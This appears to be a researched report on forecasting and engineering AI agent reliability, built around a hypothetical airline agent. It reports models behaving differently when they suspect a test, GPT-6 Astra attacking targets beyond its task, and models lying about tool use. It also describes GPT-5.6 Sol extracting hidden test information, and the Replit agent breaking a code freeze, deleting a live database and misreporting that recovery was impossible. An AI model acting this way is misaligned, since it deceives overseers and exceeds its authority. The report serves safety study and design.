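A model's written reasoning doesn't reveal all of its awareness of being tested, as Anthropic acknowledged for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also looked at the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, this analysis linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The figure was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Nobody can fill in r and s without that information.

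In a small experiment, peralice gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and tested the effect of adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a developer who tested Fable 5.2 only in obvious benchmarks could underestimate its cheating rate by a factor of about five.

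Training on material that resembles the tests can make a model more likely to recognize that it is being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that, on one set of artificial scenarios, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during post-training, which had included very similar scenarios.

A model that suspects a test can also behave worse than it would in real use. OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it believes it is in a toy environment. The UK AI Security Institute saw GPT-6 Astra attack simulated targets outside its assigned task, but could not tell how much the model's suspicion that the targets were simulated had influenced its behavior. Most of this evidence concerns cheating and deception. An agent that misreads a fare rule will probably do so whether or not it suspects a test, so the airline should worry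 most about the agent knowingly bending rules, for example by reporting a change as done before the booking system confirms it.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can avoid many of these problems by testing on conversations that have already happened. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI before and after several GPT-5 releases, in these steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
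2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use an AI grader to count the known kinds.
5. Treat those rates as a forecast, and compare them with the rates in real conversations after release.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4 the team fixed its final forecasts after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. These are some of them, as rates per 100,000 replies:

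| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast rate of this behavior was too low by a factor of 21. Most other forecasts were much closer, and across three releases the forecast and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

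Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Among 13 cases where the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right in 12 and the Challenging Prompts in 7. Replay did less well against the simplest forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better, so the study's main hypothesis failed. Among the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8. A developer who expects little change therefore gains little from replay, though nobody knows in advance which rates will change.

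Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product. When the researchers removed that source of error from their calculation, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. OpenAI has since changed the part it suspects caused most of the mismatch.

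Replay also largely avoids evaluation awareness in chat. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as for real ones.

Audits of real traffic can still miss rare failures. The team based its claim that its audit would find new kinds of misbehaviour on the assumptions that it would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times and that there would be at most ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, it could expect to find only misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000. The airline's limit for wrong cancellations is almost three times stricter than that.

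### Replaying the work of agents

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, but developers can't let an unreleased agent act on live systems to get those results. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. They then showed a judge model one real and one simulated record and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no extra help. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time of the task, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

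OpenAI used this method for GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 past tasks. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts (about 1 in 1,600) for actions that a user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for the previous model. But the simulation fooled the judge only 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records. Those records came from several models, so the comparison isn't exact. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the previous model.

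The airline can't adopt OpenAI's error figures because the comparison with rates after release covered only ChatGPT conversations without file attachments and left out businesses that build their own products on the models. The airline does have the advantage of owning the booking system, so it can restore a copy of the database as it stood at the time of each request and let the agent act on that copy. It would still have to simulate the customer's responses, for example when the agent proposes a flight that the original agent never offered.

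Outsiders without private records can make rougher estimates from public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### A safety case for wrong cancellations

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways write them, and some AI developers have begun to. To write one, the airline has to state each assumption it makes when it applies its test results to its customers.

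The airline's claim might be that in its first three months the agent will wrongly cancel no more than 1 flight per 100,000 requests, in chats in English or Portuguese about bookings made directly with the airline. The argument needs four premises, with invented evidence here:

| Premise | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made no wrong cancellations in testing | A replay of 800,000 past requests on a copy of the booking system | Many requests may come from the same few situations |
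| The checker would have caught them | It caught all 300 wrong cancellations that staff planted, so by the rule of three it misses at most 1% | Real mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones |
| The agent acts in use as it did in the replay | Forecasts for the previous version were within a factor of 2.5 of the real rates | The new version may differ from its replay in other ways |
| New requests will resemble the old ones | The mix of requests hardly changed over the past year | A storm or strike could change it overnight |

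The upper bound on wrong cancellations is then

3/800,000 × 1/0.99 × 2.5 ≈ 0.95 in 100,000,

just inside the limit. The confidence is lower than 95%, because the calculation combines two 95% bounds, and either could be wrong. It also treats the factor of 2.5 as certain.

That factor makes the third premise the easiest to challenge. The airline could have measured it only on common failures, such as misstated policies, because the previous version made too few wrong cancellations to compare. The factor may not hold for rare failures. OpenAI's worst forecast was off by a factor of 21, and an error that large would raise the bound to about 8 in 100,000, or nearly one wrong cancellation a day instead of one every ten days. Replaying more requests would lower the bound but wouldn't show that the replay was realistic.

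A reviewer who rejects the premise could still let the airline release the agent with staff approving every cancellation. After 30 days, the airline could check its forecast against 300,000 real requests.

Better evidence for that premise would have to come from many releases. Before each release, developers and the companies that use their models could publish a forecast range for the rate of each kind of agent failure, then publish the actual rate after a month of use. Enough of these pairs would show how wide the ranges need to be, and whether forecast errors for common failures help predict forecast errors for rare ones.

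## Building a dependable system around a fallible model

The airline may forecast that its agent will exceed a limit, or find the forecast too uncertain to rely on. It can still release the agent if the software and people around the model catch enough of its mistakes or keep them small. Engineers have long built dependable machines from undependable parts, mostly by repeating work and checking it. Those methods carry over only partly to language models, because copies of a model tend to fail on the same tasks.

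### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that the whole task succeeds is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. To finish 99% of such tasks, the agent would have to get 99.99% of its steps right. (pass^k uses the same formula, but there k counts attempts at a whole task.)

This estimate is too pessimistic for an agent that can repair its mistakes. If the agent notices and fixes four out of five, the remaining error rate is 0.2% per step, and it completes 82% of the tasks instead of 37%. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) made tools fail on purpose in a small test of older models. Simple agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while agents that also wrote reflections on their failures recovered from 35 of 52. But a timeout is easier to notice than a booking for the wrong Tuesday,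 because it produces an error message.

Long runs also give an agent more chances to do something harmful. If it oversteps its authority in 1 step out of 10,000, a run of 1,000 steps has a 9.5% chance of including such a step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the pre-release tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests, began monitoring whole runs and gave users more control.

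### Task length and METR's time horizons

The steps in real work are hard to count, so METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. It gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each task six times. It then fits a curve relating the chance of success to human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not the agent, which usually finishes several times faster.

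*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these estimates could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time hardly changed.

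The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple link between the horizons in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose every minute of human work in a task carries the same chance of failure, which statisticians call a constant hazard. Success then decays with task length as a radioactive substance decays with time, and the longest task an agent completes with probability p is

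T_p = T₅₀ × ln(1/p)/ln 2,

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon comes out at 0.32 of the 50% horizon, or about a third, and the 99% horizon at about one seventieth. METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. Its January 2026 revision put the doubling time since 2023 at about four months. A factor of 70 takes just over six doublings, so at the faster pace agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length a little over two years after they reached 50%.

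### Where the data depart from a constant hazard

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

| Success rate | Horizon under a constant hazard | Horizon on METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | About 30 seconds |

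The 30-second estimate comes from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to its two figures for GPT-5 and extending it to 99%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The 80% horizon is less than a fifth of the 50% horizon, not the third that a constant hazard would predict. METR (2026) suggested in a March 2026 review of its modelling assumptions that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, which would only partly close the gap. A more likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under a single constant hazard, it would have succeeded about half the time on each of those tasks.

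Mixing easy and hard tasks shortens the 80% horizon relative to the 50% horizon, because the hard tasks cause most of the early failures. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half, with a constant hazard in each half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 97 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, roughly one fifth as long.

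Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty for some tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI was nearly the same across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. If each minute of human time added the same risk of failure, a model with GPT-5's 50% horizon would fail 1% of 2-minute tasks and 14% of 30-minute tasks.

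Horizons look much shorter in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. For the leading models of September 2026, Naam's estimate of the 80% horizon on METR's scale was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the figure from inside OpenAI and 177 times the one from inside Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The exact ratios are unreliable because the 26.7 hours are a projection from other benchmarks, well beyond what METR can measure. A large gap is still plausible, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR itself found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

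OpenAI's figures also show that agents' success rates vary widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

A rebooking that takes the airline's staff ten minutes would be well within GPT-5's 80% horizon but far outside its 99% horizon. The horizons come from software tasks, so this is only an analogy, but it explains how a model that can do hours of skilled work may still be too unreliable to cancel flights unattended.

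### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A constant hazard also implies that an agent is as dependable late in a task as at the start. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list that pairs words with numbers. In each turn it receives some of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

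Accuracy fell over successive turns, even for models that were almost perfect on the first turn. A long context alone could have caused this, so the researchers rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at the same late turn. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got the next step wrong. Larger models were also affected, but models that reasoned before answering largely were not. GPT-5, for example, carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single reply.

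This effect should make failures more frequent as a task goes on, which would lengthen the 80% horizon relative to the 50% one. METR's data for GPT-5 suggest the opposite, so differences between tasks probably matter more there. The effect could still harm an airline agent's performance eighty messages into a conversation. The airline can reduce the risk by starting each stage with a fresh context that leaves out the agent's earlier attempts and contains only facts from the booking system, such as the current itinerary and the price the customer accepted.

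### Three attempts and a shared cause

Redundancy means doing the same work more than once so that one failure doesn't decide the result. Suppose the agent works out the refund for a request three times and the airline pays the amount that at least two attempts agree on. If each attempt is wrong 5% of the time, the errors are independent, and wrong attempts always give the same wrong amount, the majority is wrong with probability

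3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

Now suppose that three of the five percentage points come from a shared cause, such as an ambiguous fare rule that misleads every attempt. Voting can't correct those cases. In the other 97%, each attempt is wrong about 2.1% of the time, and the majority is wrong

0.03 + 0.97 × (3 × 0.021² − 2 × 0.021³) ≈ 3.1%

of the time. Three times the computing cost has bought a reduction from 5% to 3.1%, and more attempts could never bring it below 3%.

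Using models from different companies should help, but only to a limited extent, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, independent random guesses among the three wrong ones would match only a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when their developers and designs differed. Some of the shared errors may be correct answers marked wrong by a faulty answer key, but this is very unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

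The correlation between models' errors also makes the common practice of having one model grade another less reliable. Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. The airline can still pass requests to staff when models disagree, but agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than the calculation that assumes independent errors suggests.

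### A million steps without an error

Voting can work very well on the right task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the system made all of them correctly.

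The model got about 0.2% of moves wrong, so without correction it had practically no chance of finishing. The researchers made each move a separate request, which contained only the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. They sampled answers until one move was three votes ahead of any other. They also discarded unusually long or badly formatted answers, since these often came from muddled reasoning.

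If the model is right with probability p and its errors all fall on one wrong move, a lead of k votes gives the right move with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.998 and k = 3, the wrong move wins about 8 times in a billion. Over a million moves, the chance of failure is below 1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

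The method depends on features that most work lacks. Every position in the puzzle has only one right next move, so the votes can be compared exactly. The position contains all the information the model needs, and the researchers supplied the rule, so the model never had to plan. The model also has to be right more often than wrong on every step. If its accuracy on a step is 40%, the same vote lowers it to 23%, and one such step is enough to ruin the task.

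The airline could use voting to read a fare code or a date from a page of booking data. Voting would help much less with deciding whether a customer's story counts as a medical problem, because the attempts may share a misunderstanding and nobody has supplied a rule for deciding.

### Checks outside the model

An outside check compares the model's answer with something the model didn't produce, while a vote only compares the model's answers with one another. If each step has a 1% error rate, a check catches 99% of the errors, and the agent's retries eventually work, about 1 step in 10,000 still goes wrong. A task of 100 steps then succeeds 99% of the time, up from 37% without the check.

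Programmers test code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones, but these tests don't cover inputs that nobody chose. A rule checker covers every case its rule describes. For example, the airline's payment system can compare each refund with €500, and its booking system can refuse any change whose flight or price differs from what the customer accepted. Neither check needs a language model, so an ambiguous message can't make it fail.

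A model can write a proof in a language such as Lean, where every step has to follow from fixed rules of logic and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. An invalid proof fails the check, however unreliable the model is. Software engineers can use the same method to prove that a program meets a specification for all inputs.

All of these need a definition of correct behavior that is precise enough for a program to evaluate. The airline can write one for "never refund more than the customer paid" but not for "treat a bereaved customer kindly". A valid proof can also be useless if the theorem doesn't express what people meant. For example, a program might provably refund the right amount under last year's fare rules.

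A model that must pass a check may also find a way around it. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In some cases the model extracted information about hidden tests instead of solving the task. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. A developer should therefore keep the tests, and the program that runs them, where the agent can't read or change them.

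The need for a checkable specification also affects which abilities improve, because reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can confirm success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The tasks on which agents most need outside checks may therefore be the ones where nobody knows how to write those checks.

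### Limits on what the agent may do

Where no check can establish that an action is right, the airline can limit how much harm a wrong one does. The 2026 Singapore Consensus has a companion report on agents in which Bengio and colleagues set out ten principles. The first is least privilege, meaning that an agent should have only the access its task requires. Others include interruptibility and human oversight. For the airline's agent, the main limits could look like this:

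| Limit | For the airline's agent | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | It can open only the booking of the customer who has passed the identity check | A temporary key for that one booking |
| Reversible actions | It reserves the new seat before giving up the old one, and a cancellation takes effect after 30 minutes | The booking system |
| Confirmation | The customer presses a button beside the exact flight and price | The airline's website |
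| Fallback to a person | Two failed attempts to change a booking end the agent's access and alert staff | The scaffold |

None of these depends on the model behaving correctly. If the airline only writes "never open another customer's booking" in the agent's instructions, privacy depends on the model following that instruction every time. With a temporary key, a mistaken request for another booking fails. Restricting access like this is probably the only practical way to approach a limit of one privacy failure in a million, since the airline could never test the model enough to show that it meets that limit on its own.

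These limits have drawbacks. A 30-minute delay keeps a seat empty when the airline could have sold it, and an agent that can open only one booking can't help a family that made two. Some actions can't be made reversible. The airline can't unsend an email containing a passenger's address, so it needs stronger checks before sending one than before changing a seat.

The timing of the fallback matters too. Software companies are discussing whether AI agents should respond first when a service breaks down and call a person only if they can't fix it. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepts that this will often work but worries that in some incidents the agents will make things worse before anyone steps in. Staff would then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents had done since, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. This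 is only a prediction, but it is a good reason to cap failed attempts and give staff a switch that stops the agent at once. An abstention threshold doesn't replace the cap, because an agent can be confident in a wrong repair even after earlier ones have failed.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent on Replit, a platform for writing and running software. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to his public account, the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the platform's rollback function anyway, and it worked.

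The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent could still alter the live database, so one misjudged command was enough to delete its data. Under least privilege, the agent would have worked on a separate development copy without credentials for the live database, and the same command would have destroyed only test data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development and live databases.

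The other safeguards look weaker here. A confirmation step would have prevented the deletion only if the platform had enforced it and Lemkin had understood the command. Voting might have failed because another copy of the model, given the same misleading information, could have chosen the same command. The rollback only limited the damage, and it depended on Lemkin doubting the agent's report. An agent's account of what it has done therefore can't replace a log that the platform keeps.

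### When a person has to approve

Human review is the safeguard that companies choose most readily, but they use it where errors are rare, and rarity makes reviewers more likely to miss an error. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for objects such as tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners do. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

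That would change the airline's earlier calculation, in which the agent got 1 refund decision in 500 wrong and reviewers caught 95% of the mistakes. If they missed 30%, 6 wrong refunds in 10,000 requests would get through instead of 1. Reviewing a refund differs from searching a picture, but the agent's errors are rarer than the rarest targets in that experiment.

A machine's suggestion can also lead an expert to the wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

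To account for this, the airline could have software check the amounts and dates, and ask staff only about the part that needs judgement. Staff could record their own decision before seeing the agent's, at least for expensive cases, although that saves less time. The airline can also plant known errors among the real requests, so that mistakes don't become so rare that staff miss them. Tracking how many of the planted errors staff catch lets the airline notice a falling catch rate before customers are affected.

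### Why teams of agents can do worse than one

A company might instead divide the work among several agents and have them check each other. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested how well this preserves the behaviour of a single agent in *Aligning AI Teams*. In their main task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients and treating nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

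The researchers compared a single agent doing the whole job with a team in which a project manager split the job among eight coders who couldn't message each other. All nine team members ran on the same model. The researchers tried five Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

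A more capable model doesn't always have a larger gap. In a second task, where agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't use tests of one agent, or the same team's record on another task, to predict how a team will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, group members' tendency to leave a problem to someone else. They used a language model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Coders who saw a problem outside their own module often explained it away or left it to others, which is reasonable for an agent trained to stay within its assigned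 task. The table shows each arrangement's gain in sepsis cases caught over the plain team, before and after the researchers controlled for those three behaviours.

| Arrangement | Gain | Gain left after accounting for the behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
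| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document, a specification, before dividing the work. Together, the lead and the document brought sepsis results back to the single agent's range for every model. On the recommender, they nearly did the same for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. The document hardly affected testing or repairs, and seems to have worked by making each coder's own choices more cautious.

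Having agents review each other's modules didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but not consistently. A single agent needed both the duty to look at the whole system and the authority to change it.

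The statistical explanation is less well supported than the experimental results. The researchers assigned the arrangements but not the three behaviours, so another difference between runs could affect both the behaviours and the results. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support every judgement with a quotation. On the recommender, the behaviours consistently helped explain the gap only for Opus 4.7. In a further test with consulting proposals, a team with an independent ethics lead scored above a single agent on Claude Opus 4.1, but most other models had smaller gaps to begin with. All the models came from Anthropic, and the goals conflicted by design, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about ordinary office work.

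If the airline splits group bookings among agents that search for flights, check fares and take payment, it should give one agent responsibility for the complete itinerary and the power to stop payment. If that agent runs on the same model as the others, it may share their mistakes, so rule checkers should still verify what they can.

### Safeguards that fail together

The airline will want to combine these measures. Suppose the agent proposes a wrong cancellation in 1 request out of 1,000. Software catches 90% of those, and customers catch 90% of the rest when they read the confirmation. If the safeguards fail independently, 1 request in 100,000 ends in a wrong cancellation, which is the airline's limit. But when an itinerary has two flights on the same day, the software and the customer might both miss the error. If customers miss half of the errors that get past the software, the rate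 is 1 in 20,000, five times the limit.

Published evaluations usually score one safeguard at a time, so they can't show whether two safeguards miss the same errors or different ones. Researchers could collect a few thousand real agent errors, run each one past every safeguard, and publish which ones missed it. A company could then see which second safeguard catches the errors its first one misses. The best safeguard to pair with a rule checker, a second model or a human reviewer may well not be the one with the highest catch rate on its own.

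## Keeping behaviour stable after release

The airline's tests and safeguards apply to the agent it releases, but the agent and the questions it gets will soon change. The airline may fine-tune the model on its own conversations. The developer may replace the model with a newer one or change the software that runs it. Customers will start asking about fares that didn't exist when the airline wrote its tests. Any of these can change how often the agent fails, even if nobody meant to change its behaviour.

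### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Companies fine-tune models to teach them a house style or a specialist task. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether such training affects safety. They trained two chat models on public datasets of ordinary requests and helpful answers, making one pass through each, and then gave the models harmful requests.

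| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

The damage was consistently among the worst for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. A higher learning rate or smaller batches generally made it worse. Mixing 500 examples of refusals into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 19.7%, but using 1,000 examples didn't reduce it further. These models are old, and they were probably fragile partly because their refusals depended so heavily on the first few words of a reply.

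### The alignment-collapse argument

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric explanation. A model with a billion weights is a point in a billion-dimensional space, and training moves that point. Movement in most directions hardly affects safety, but a small step in a few of them does a lot of damage. If harmless fine-tuning moved the model in a random direction, it would almost entirely miss those few and should be safe.

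Their answer is that the path of training bends. At each moment, training moves the weights in the direction that most reduces errors on the new task, and this direction changes as the weights change. A car that sets off parallel to a cliff can still reach the edge if the road curves. The argument needs three conditions:

1. Safety is sensitive to only a few directions, and strongly so.
2. Training starts out almost at right angles to those directions.
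3. The path then bends towards them, with a strength of at least γ.

The movement into the sensitive directions then grows like the distance covered by a car accelerating from rest, as ½γt² after training time t. The loss of safety is at least half the square of that movement. If the path starts exactly at right angles, then to a first approximation

loss of safety ≥ ½ × (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time multiplies this minimum loss by 16. A tenth of the way through training, the loss is a ten-thousandth of its final value, so an early safety check could look reassuring.

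The proof covers only early training, while the weights have moved little. It treats training as a smooth, continuous process and, in its main version, assumes that the starting model already behaves exactly as intended. The loss of safety that Springer and colleagues call "structurally inevitable" is inevitable only if all three conditions hold. They didn't measure the bending, because doing so takes too much computation for models of this size.

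Their experiments tested other parts of the theory. In two small models, sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions, as predicted. When all the weights were trained, a score for how far fine-tuning had moved them in those directions mostly separated dangerous datasets from harmless ones. The score didn't do so for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. None of the experiments tracked the damage over time, so the fourth-power law is untested.

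The size of the damage also varied widely. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, training on 100 maths word problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.42 but Llama-3.2-3B's only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, the Llama model's score fell slightly, to 1.10, which contradicts Springer and colleagues' statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

### When safety training survived

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) expected to find the same erosion in agents but mostly didn't. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent, another simulates its tools, and a third scores the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say by how much.

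Four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights did poorly on safety at first, because they tended to act at the first opportunity. One simply guessed the new dose. Plaut therefore trained them for safety with DPO, then for helpfulness, and calculated how much of the safety gain survived:

persistence = (S_both − S_help) ÷ (S_safe − S_help).

S_safe is the safety score after safety training alone, S_help the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_both the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Scores of 2.5, 1.5 and 2.34 would give a persistence of 84%, the average Plaut found. Persistence in individual models ranged from 64% to 105%.

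Across all the training sequences, models that became safer also became less helpful, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. Training for both at once produced a model that fell on the same line, even though the training data included agents such as GPT-5.1 that did well on both.

The helpfulness training might also have been too weak to undo the safety training. If it had no effect, safety persistence would be 100%, and helpfulness persistence, measured with safety training second, would be zero. The averages were 84% for safety and 4% to 11% for helpfulness, fairly close to that pattern. Plaut doubts this explanation but hasn't ruled it out.

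### Why the studies disagree

Plaut presents the result as a new line of analysis that doesn't contradict the chat studies. Those studies measured whether models refuse harmful requests, whereas Plaut mostly measured whether agents take care with legitimate ones. This difference seems to matter more than whether the model uses tools, because Plaut cites other studies of agents in which later training did weaken refusals.

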